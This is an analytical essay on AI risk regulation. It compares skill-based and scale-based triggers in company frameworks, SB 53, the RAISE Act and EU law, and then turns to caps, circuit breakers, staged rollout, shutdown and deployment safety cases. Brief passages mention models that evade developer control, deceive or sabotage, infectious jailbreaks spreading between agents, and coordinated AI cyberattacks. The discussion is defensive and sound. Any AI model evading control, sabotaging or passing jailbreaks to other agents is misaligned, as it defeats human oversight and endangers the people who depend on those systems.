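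These percentages are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as measured frequencies. Different experts may have imagined quite different events, and the threshold is low compared with some others. Forecasting tournaments, one of which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Small harms can also add up to a loss of $100 billion. At the 2025 rate, Americans' reported losses to online crime would pass that total in five years, although AI probably causes only part of those losses.

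The study didn't distinguish harms caused by weak systems from harms caused by strong ones, so it doesn't show whether ceilings work. But the experts' comments suggest why some risks would remain under a ceiling. They expected data centres to keep using large amounts of energy and AI companies to be best placed to profit from AI. A test showing that a model can't help make a weapon is irrelevant to both risks.

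## Do laws and company safety frameworks count scale or skill?

The laws that bind AI companies and the safety frameworks they write for themselves need a trigger, a fact about a model or service that brings extra duties into force. The trigger can be based on skill (what the model can do) or scale (how widely people use it). The main frameworks are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

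| Regime | Main trigger | Harm it has in view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Skill, plus access and reliance in one case and the pace of AI progress in another | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| OpenAI | Skill | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Skill | Harm "at severe scale" |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from one incident |
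| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Skill like that of the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Significant impact on the EU market |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Four broad kinds of risk, with no minimum size |

The computing power used to train a model is a rough proxy for its skill, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The American laws resemble the company frameworks partly because lawmakers built on those frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

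### Company thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four "capability or usage" thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose expertise a new weapon of this kind requires. Neither of these two thresholds depends on the number of copies of the model.

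The third threshold takes authority into account. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act alone and deceive, so they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. A modest model could meet this threshold if a company gave it more access. Knight's router could trade with the firm's money, but it would not have met the threshold because it could not deceive anyone.

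The fourth threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation is probably doubling the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In documentation for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold. So a company's threshold can depend on more than what any one model can do.

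None of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how many copies of a model are running or whether they would fail together. The company promises a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models. These reports must cover the models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards. They could include the number of copies or users under a heading for other relevant factors, but the policy doesn't require it.

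OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model to reach the Critical level, in September 2026. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A single copy could meet this description, which concerns skill rather than the number of copies deployed.

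OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition excludes much of the harm that accumulates slowly, on the reasonable assumption that people will have time to correct it. Robodebt is a warning that time may not be enough, since the Australian government had four years to correct its mistake. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The criteria may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

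Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. One of them covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This level comes closest to counting scale, because persuasion would usually have to affect many people to cause severe harm. But it depends on how persuasive the model is, so a weakly persuasive model could stay below it while talking to a billion people.

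### "A single incident"

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must also have done one of three things:

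1. It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates through separate events. Americans reported losing far more than $1 billion to online crime in 2025, but those losses came from about a million complaints. Even if one AI model had helped with every fraud, no single incident would have come close to $1 billion.

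The legal wording is less clear for a common-mode failure. Suppose a bad update causes an AI agent to take $15 from each of 100 million people in one morning. A court could reasonably treat the $1.5 billion loss as one incident with one cause. That argument would be much weaker if the agent took the same money over four years under a mistaken rule.

Removing the word "single" wouldn't bring most aggregate hazards under the law, because the list of conduct it covers is also narrow. The CrowdStrike outage was a single incident, and Parametrix estimated the loss at more than five times the $1 billion limit. But crashing computers by accident isn't an attack or an evasion of control, so an AI model that made the same mistake would probably fall outside the definition too.

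New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a different definition. It covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and had no explicit requirement that the harm come from a single incident. But it did require either a weapon or a crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments replaced this definition with one modelled on California's.

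Companies don't necessarily use these legal definitions in their own policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act counts both skill and reach. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to things like health, safety or fundamental rights, and be able to spread widely through the products that companies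 build on them.

These duties can also apply to a model below the computing threshold if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it also considers the number of registered end users.

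This seems to provide a way to regulate a weak but popular model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a legal analysis, explains why it may not work. The difficulty is the word "specific", which has at least three possible meanings:

1. The kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Discrimination would not count, because older models discriminate too.
2. The risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons might count, because advanced models may help more.
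3. The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. Large-scale discrimination could then count.

The analysis favours the third meaning as policy but concludes that the second fits the Act best. Under the second meaning, if a weak model and an advanced one are equally likely to discriminate, the discrimination isn't a systemic risk in the legal sense, however many people either model affects. The analysis also objects that a model can lose its classification when better models appear, even if people use it as before.

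The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also lists features that make a risk more serious, including speed, compounding effects, difficulty of reversal and dependence on reach. These features describe aggregate hazards well. The Code also includes the number of users and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk, but only developers whose models are already classed as posing systemic risk have to consider them.

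A separate part of the Act sets duties for systems used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and welfare, whatever the model's general ability, though the EU has moved to postpone them. These duties would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

### The Digital Services Act

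The Digital Services Act bases its systemic-risk duties on reach. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, reduce them and pay for independent audits. The four kinds of risk are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, children and well-being, including gender-based violence.

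These basic duties don't depend on how sophisticated a platform's algorithm is, so they apply to a platform with a chronological feed as well as one that ranks posts with the latest AI. The assessment must still consider how any recommender system affects the risks.

The Act covers only search engines and services that distribute users' content to the public, so it would not have applied to CrowdStrike's security software or Amazon's database. Reach is also a poor measure of some dangers. Knight's router did its damage while handling only a few hundred customer orders, and the market access rule covered it because that rule applies to brokers of any size.

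### A weak model with 100 million users

Suppose a company offers a cheap AI model that helps people fill in tax forms. Training it took 3 × 10^24 operations, and tests find no dangerous abilities. It has 100 million users, half of them in the EU, and 20,000 European businesses have built it into their products. A faulty update then makes it leave out a tax allowance, and each user overpays by $30, for a total loss of $3 billion.

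The three company frameworks would not have required any special safeguards, because the model is far below their weapons, cyber and research thresholds. The loss is also much smaller than what OpenAI calls "severe harm", and the users could probably get refunds.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply, because training the model took only 3 percent of the computing power in their threshold. The model is also below the AI Act's threshold, but the Commission could try to designate it as posing systemic risk because of its business users. The developer could make a strong argument that mistakes on tax forms are not specific to the most advanced models.

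The Digital Services Act would not cover the model as a separate app. But if a social network with more than 45 million EU users added it to its service, the network would have to consider the risk, probably under consumer protection, which the Act includes among fundamental rights. In either case, consumer and liability law might help users recover their money, but only after the loss.

Replacing the model with a far more capable one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would not improve the result much. The developer would then have duties under the AI Act and, if its revenue was high enough, under the American laws. But a tax mistake would still not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the safety framework that the law requires might never mention it.

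### The defence of capability tests

What these regimes measure is reasonable for the harms they were mainly meant to prevent, such as biological weapons, where one capable copy might be enough and nobody could reverse the damage. A rule based on user numbers could also take effect too late. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish their user numbers every six months, and the strictest duties begin four months after the Commission designates a service. A platform that passed 45 million users just after publishing its figures could therefore go ten months or more without those duties.

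Developers, by contrast, can test a model's capabilities before release, and they control both the model and the decision to release it. How widely the model is used depends on customers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, note that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them. Companies that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, and users understand their own situation but may not know the model's weaknesses. It would be hard to hold a developer responsible before release for the number of banks that later adopt its model.

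Simple thresholds also have practical advantages. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* accepts that a law may reasonably cover only some risky models, to spare small companies, give clear rules or concentrate enforcement where it matters most. It objects that the AI Act turns this practical choice into a claim about which models can cause systemic risk.

The advantage in measurement may be shrinking. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. By November it was relying on expectations about future models. Counting users is easier than ruling out a threshold or predicting what future models will do, at least for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

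### What deployment measures could add

The best case for counting scale is that it would cover harms that capability tests were never meant to find. A regulator could keep the existing tests and add a few measures after release:

- **Scale:** how many copies run and how many actions they take each day
- **Authority:** how much money they can move, or how many decisions they can issue, without a person's approval
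- **Correlation:** how many organisations in one industry depend on the same model or supplier

The tax model would stand out on all three measures if the company reported them. None of them would prove it was dangerous, since a harmless program that writes birthday poems could also have 100 million users. The measures would help identify which systems deserve a closer look, which is how the Digital Services Act uses its threshold of 45 million users.

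Correlation is the hardest for one company to measure, because it depends on what its rivals' customers use. A regulator can collect that information, as the Bank of England did with its survey on financial firms' cloud suppliers. Kohli calculates the chance that two clients share a provider from market shares alone. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already lets supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical, based partly on how much financial firms rely on it and how hard it would be to replace.

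Reporting these measures could burden small companies, and customers may not want to disclose what their systems can do. Developers can't count the copies of models that anyone can download, so regulators would have to ask the organisations that use those models.

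## Which limits work without knowing in advance what will fail?

A hazard-agnostic limit caps damage without anyone having to know in advance what will go wrong. A household fuse, for example, cuts the current when too much flows, whatever the cause. Testing, by contrast, helps mainly with the failures that testers think of, and nobody at Knight, CrowdStrike or Amazon had thought of the one that happened. Counting copies, authority and shared suppliers can show a regulator which deployments deserve a closer look, but it doesn't limit the damage when one of them fails. Hazard-agnostic limits work by reducing scale, correlation or coupling, and most have side effects.

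### Caps on volume, spending and position

A cap limits what a system can do, such as how many orders it sends in a minute, how much money it spends in a day or how many shares it holds. Caps reduce scale, authority or both. They work even if nobody knows what is wrong with the system, so an enforced position limit would have stopped Knight's router whatever the bug was.

A cap works only if every action has to pass through it after the last step at which one action can become many. Knight checked its customers' orders before the router multiplied them, which was too early. Telling an AI agent to spend no more than $1,000 isn't such a cap either, because the fault may lie in how the agent follows instructions. Separate software has to enforce the limit by refusing any payment that would exceed it. In June 2026 a group of financial firms and academics discussed such "execution boundaries",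 which separate a model's unpredictable reasoning from the actions a system carries out. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members thought the technical means of building such guardrails were increasingly well established.

A spending cap also has to apply to the whole fleet, because a limit on each copy lets total spending grow with the number of copies. A shared counter can enforce the total cap only if it is up to date. If the fleet can spend $600 a second and the counter runs 30 seconds late, spending can pass the cap by $18,000. If the counter runs an hour late, as a monitoring program might under heavy load, the excess can reach about $2.2 million. The software should therefore refuse payments whenever it can't confirm the current total.

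A cap may block legitimate business on a busy day. An attacker could also use up the allowance so that genuine customers get nothing.

A limit that refuses new orders is usually safer than a rule that forces a system to act, like the volatility targets that made Kohli's simulated agents sell together. But a refusal can still do harm if others depend on the action. In 2010, for example, position limits may have stopped the arbitrageurs who normally linked the E-mini to the share market from trading.

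### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

A circuit breaker halts activity when some measure, usually a price, crosses a threshold. It reduces coupling by giving people time to act. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause in E-mini futures seems to have helped, whereas in the stock market individual firms paused their own trading while the market stayed open. American regulators responded with limit up-limit down, a rule that pauses trading in a single share on every venue at once.

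*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a study by two SEC economists, describes the trading-pause rule. For most of the day, a large company's shares could trade only within 5 percent of a reference price, roughly their average price over the previous five minutes. If the reference price was $100 and the lowest offer to sell stayed at $95 for more than 15 seconds, trading stopped for at least five minutes. The limit was 10 percent for most smaller companies, and both limits doubled during the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

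Because the reference price follows the market, the rule catches only fast falls. A share that lost half a percent every minute would lose about a quarter of its value in an hour without triggering a pause.

On 24 August 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after bad news from Asia. Many of the worst price swings were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they need reliable prices for the shares in it to do this.

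That morning many of those prices were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opened its shares partly by hand, and by 9:35 had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it listed, according to an SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The number of waiting orders for funds was more than 90 percent lower than usual. SPY, an S&P 500 fund, fell as much as 7.8 percent below its previous close, while another fund tracking the same index was down about 15 percent when trading in it first stopped.

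InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. The halts then made it harder for prices to recover. According to the magazine Financial Advisor, the SEC's staff found that the exchange NYSE Arca allowed only small price changes when a fund reopened. A fund that had fallen far below its value couldn't return to it in one step, and the narrow limits may have caused further halts. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, also complained in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that exchanges had no common rules for reopening.

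The late openings and halts don't explain everything, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also fell much further than the shares it held, all of which had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds whose waiting orders shrank most were five times as likely to pause as those whose orders shrank least. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, which suggests that investors were rushing to sell the American market as a whole. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products never halted, so the rule disrupted a minority of funds for a morning.

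A separate breaker, which halts all American share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, didn't trigger because the official index showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. The index was using the previous Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. A breaker can fail if its measurements are wrong, and they may be least reliable in an emergency. Here the failure may have been lucky, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40 and a 15-minute halt could have delayed its recovery.

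### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5 percent move in an index of 300 large companies would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would end it for the day (Chennai Centre for China Studies). Prices reached the first threshold just after 1:10 p.m. that day and fell rapidly again when trading resumed (CFA Institute, *China's Circuit Breaker*, 2016). On 7 January the market was open for only 29 minutes (CISI, *Circuit breakers*). Regulators then withdrew the rule after four days of use.

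The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt and so bring it closer. Suppose the market is down 4 percent and will close if the loss reaches 5 percent. An investor who may need cash that afternoon has a reason to sell now, even if the price seems too low. Each such sale moves the price towards the threshold and gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

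Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model to study how the prospect of a trading halt affects a market. Investors can't adjust their holdings to news during a halt, so shares become riskier to hold as one approaches, and their price has to fall further to attract buyers. Using E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020, Chen and colleagues found that prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased as the market approached the American threshold for a halt. This fits the model, but prices also tend to swing more in falling markets without a circuit breaker, so the data don't show how much the breaker added.

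Hui Chen, one of the four economists, argues that a breaker's threshold should depend on how much prices normally move (Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). If daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, a 5 percent fall happens about six times a year. If the standard deviation is 1 percent, a 7 percent fall should almost never happen, though real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. China's first threshold was lower than the American one, even though its market was more volatile. China's two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, while the first two American ones were six points apart.

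The evidence from China is thin because the rule lasted only four days. Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility, but *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Both studies have to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the bad news that was driving prices down. According to BloombergQuint's *Circuit Breakers*, most academic studies describe breakers as prudent but offer little evidence that they reduce panic selling or calm the market afterwards.

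The magnet effect occurs only when people or programs can see a halt coming and would lose by waiting. A faulty program that issues refunds won't speed up as it nears a cap, but customers might rush to claim refunds if they learned that refunds were about to stop.

### Staged release and rollback

Staged release, the remedy that CrowdStrike adopted, reduces correlation because a faulty update reaches only a few copies at first.

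A staged rollout catches more faults when the first group takes more actions. Suppose a fleet handles a million conversations a day and 1 percent of it runs an update for a day before the rest. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 will probably appear about ten times. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing, but it would affect only about ten conversations a day in the full fleet. Staging is therefore best at catching common faults, which do the most damage unless a rare fault is very harmful each time it occurs.

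Rollback, or returning to the previous version, shortens a failure that staging has missed. It requires an old version that still works under current conditions, and an untested rollback can go badly, as it did for Knight's technicians. Rollback also restores only the program and does not recover money already paid out.

Many organisations can't roll out the most important changes in stages. At the consortium's February meeting, members said that firms had limited control over changes that outside suppliers made, often at short notice (Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)). Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that nobody can assume the version testers approved is still running. A contract could give customers the right to keep the old version for a few weeks, but this would also delay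 security fixes. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw in systems that haven't installed the fix.

### Deliberate variety

Variety also makes systems less likely to fail together. Varying the settings of safety rules across systems is an easy way to add it, and was one of the measures that together cut losses by 63 percent in Kohli's simulation. Using different models is harder and less certain to work, since they often make similar mistakes.

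Variety may be especially useful when a failure can spread by message. Clymer and colleagues discuss infectious jailbreaks, inputs that make an AI system break its rules and pass the same input to other systems. If each infected agent contacts five others and all of them are vulnerable, R, the average number of agents each one infects, is 5 and the infection can spread through the fleet. If differences between the agents leave only 15 percent vulnerable, R falls to 0.75 and an outbreak infects four agents on average. Limiting how many agents each one can contact lowers R too. Clymer and colleagues also suggest quarantining infected systems, but warn that this may come too late if the infection doesn't show at first.

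Running several versions means more software to maintain and test, and customers may object if two agents treat the same complaint differently. Members of the Bank of England's consortium also warned that firms with different models could still fail together because they share infrastructure.

### Slack and shutdown

Slack, such as spare time, staff or equipment, reduces coupling. For example, a 24-hour wait before a payment leaves an account lets staff cancel any mistaken payment they find within a day. Delays make a service less useful when its purpose is speed, and competition encourages firms to remove them. Delays can also create a backlog, like the one that prolonged the Amazon outage.

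Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has suggested larger forms of slack. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from "bare metal" (empty machines). She also raised the possibility of one institution taking over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022.

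Shutting a system down reduces its scale to zero and cuts the links through which a failure spreads, but everything that relied on the system must then work without it. Some members of the consortium worried that a kill switch could also block payments across the financial system. A narrower stop may be better. If an agent that answers questions and issues refunds starts to misbehave, staff could remove its ability to issue refunds and let it keep answering questions.

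Staff need to rehearse any shutdown, including the decision to shut down, the handover to people or a simpler system, and the restart. A timed drill could reveal, for example, that only one employee has the right password.

### Market-wide stops for AI agents

In the same speech, given on 30 June 2026 at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal, Breeden raised market-wide stops for AI trading as a question for research, not a firm proposal. These stops, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The research includes BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which the Bank for International Settlements and the British and German central banks are observing agents built on language models as they manage portfolios in a simulated market. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that by 30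 September the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for such a switch before regulation.

A stop that applied only to AI agents would need a way to identify them. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Stopping only the agents could also leave too few buyers in an open market, as in 2010. Halting everyone avoids that but prevents investors who need to trade from doing so. Agents that plan ahead might learn to sell before a stop, which would strengthen the magnet effect.

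Having a person approve each action is too slow for trading. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so if each approval took ten seconds, the firm would have needed 15,000 people approving trades at once. Breeden said relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". Consortium members added that agents may act too fast even for kill switches that depend on staff referring a problem to their managers.

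People can still set the limits beforehand and decide when to restart. Many financial firms already work this way. In the Bank's October survey, 46 percent of firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants stronger safeguards as agents gain authority and independence.

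### A safety case for a whole deployment

These limits could support a safety case for a whole deployment, which would differ from an argument that one model is incapable of causing catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues propose a structure for such a case. Developers describe everything they plan to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the AI, and list the outcomes they consider unacceptable. They justify their assumptions about the setting, then divide the deployment into subsystems, such as one agent and the program that monitors it. They estimate the risk from each subsystem acting alone, then from subsystems interacting.

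For the last step, Clymer and colleagues ask what many systems could do together more easily than one, and whether they are able and likely to do it. Most of their examples involve AI systems deliberately cooperating, for example by launching many cyberattacks at once to overwhelm defenders. An analysis of individually weak systems should put more weight on accidents, such as shared faults, cascading failures or small losses that add up.

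Suppose a company runs 10,000 customer service agents, each handling 100 conversations a day. Normally 4 percent of conversations end in a refund, averaging $25, so the fleet pays out $1 million a day, or about $42,000 an hour. No refund can exceed $50. The company decides that no single fault should cost it more than $500,000. Its safety case might make these claims:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Who holds it if many firms use the agents |
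|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No more than 10,000 copies run | Server records | The supplier |
| Authority | Separate payment software refuses refunds above $50 each or $100,000 in any hour | Attempts to exceed both limits | Each firm and its payment company |
| Correlation | An update reaches 1 percent of copies for a day before the rest | Release records, and tests that give many copies the same input | The supplier |
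| Coupling | Refunds wait 24 hours, and other services work without the agents | Records of cancelled refunds, and exercises with the agents switched off | Each firm, its bank and its cloud provider |
| Recovery time | Staff can remove the power to pay within an hour of an alarm, and check a random sample of refunds every day | Timed drills and the results of the checks | Each firm |

Suppose that staging fails and a bad update makes every copy pay $50 in every conversation. Without limits, the company would lose about $2.1 million an hour. With the cap, payments stop after about three minutes and an alarm sounds. Even if staff take the full hour and the cap allows a second round of payments, the loss is about $200,000. Staff can probably cancel most of that during the 24-hour wait. Genuine customers can't get refunds until the company fixes the fault.

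If staging works, the same update reaches only 100 copies, which approve about $21,000 of refunds an hour. That probably wouldn't trigger the cap, but it amounts to about 420 refunds an hour when 17 would be normal. A person or a program has to compare the updated copies with the others to notice the difference.

A cap alone would miss a slower fault. If the agents start paying refunds in 6 percent of conversations instead of 4 percent, the hourly total stays well below $100,000, but the extra payments cost $500,000 a day, or over $180 million in a year. A third of all refunds would then be wrong, so if staff checked 20 at random, the chance of finding no mistake would be about one in 3,000.

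None of this protects customers whom the agents wrongly refuse. If every copy started rejecting valid requests, customers would lose about $1 million a day while the company's refund costs fell to zero. A cap works whatever the cause of a failure, but it limits only the kind of harm it measures. The company would also need an alarm for unusually few refunds and an easy way for customers to reach a person. If the agents can read customers' addresses, the company would also need a separate limit on how many records they can open.

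The authority claim is the most important because the cap would still hold even if the company accidentally ran 20,000 copies. It is also one of the easiest to test, since engineers can send the payment software too many requests without involving the AI. The correlation claim is the weakest because release records can't rule out a shared cause that nobody has noticed.

The claims may also fail together. Suppose there is a one in 50 chance that a bad update gets past staging, and a one in 1,000 chance that the cap isn't working on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is one in 50,000. But if the same engineers maintain both, and a mistake that defeats staging also disables the cap one time in ten, the chance is one in 500.

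Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators approve a deployment for a limited period, have auditors keep checking it, and review a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. For the refund fleet, approval could also lapse whenever the company raised the cap or ran more copies.

### When many firms deploy

The company in this example can collect nearly all the evidence itself. Now suppose that one company supplies 500 retailers with 20 agents each, every retailer has 2,000 conversations a day, and an update raises the share that end in a refund from 4 to 4.4 percent. Each retailer would see about 88 refunds a day instead of 80, which it wouldn't notice that day because its count normally varies by about nine either way. Across all 500 retailers, daily refunds would rise from 40,000 to 44,000, when the normal variation is only about 200. Someone with the combined figures could see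 the fault in a day, whereas a single retailer might need weeks.

The consortium made the same point about banks in June. Its members thought that errors spreading slowly across firms might show up only when somebody compared them, and that testing for contagion could need several firms to take part. They also suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents.

Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of safety cases, with a government body or accredited outsiders checking each one. It would let overseers compare systems and see which ones rely on the same model. It could also collect the retailers' refund totals. However, competing firms may be reluctant to share them, and the registry would become a valuable target for thieves.

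Recovery time is harder to establish for many firms at once than for one. Each retailer may have shown in a drill that it can switch to human staff within an hour, but if many hire the same call centre, that centre can't serve them all on the same morning. Breeden argued that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely and improve their stress tests for it. For the retailers, that would mean a joint exercise in which they all switched off their agents at once.
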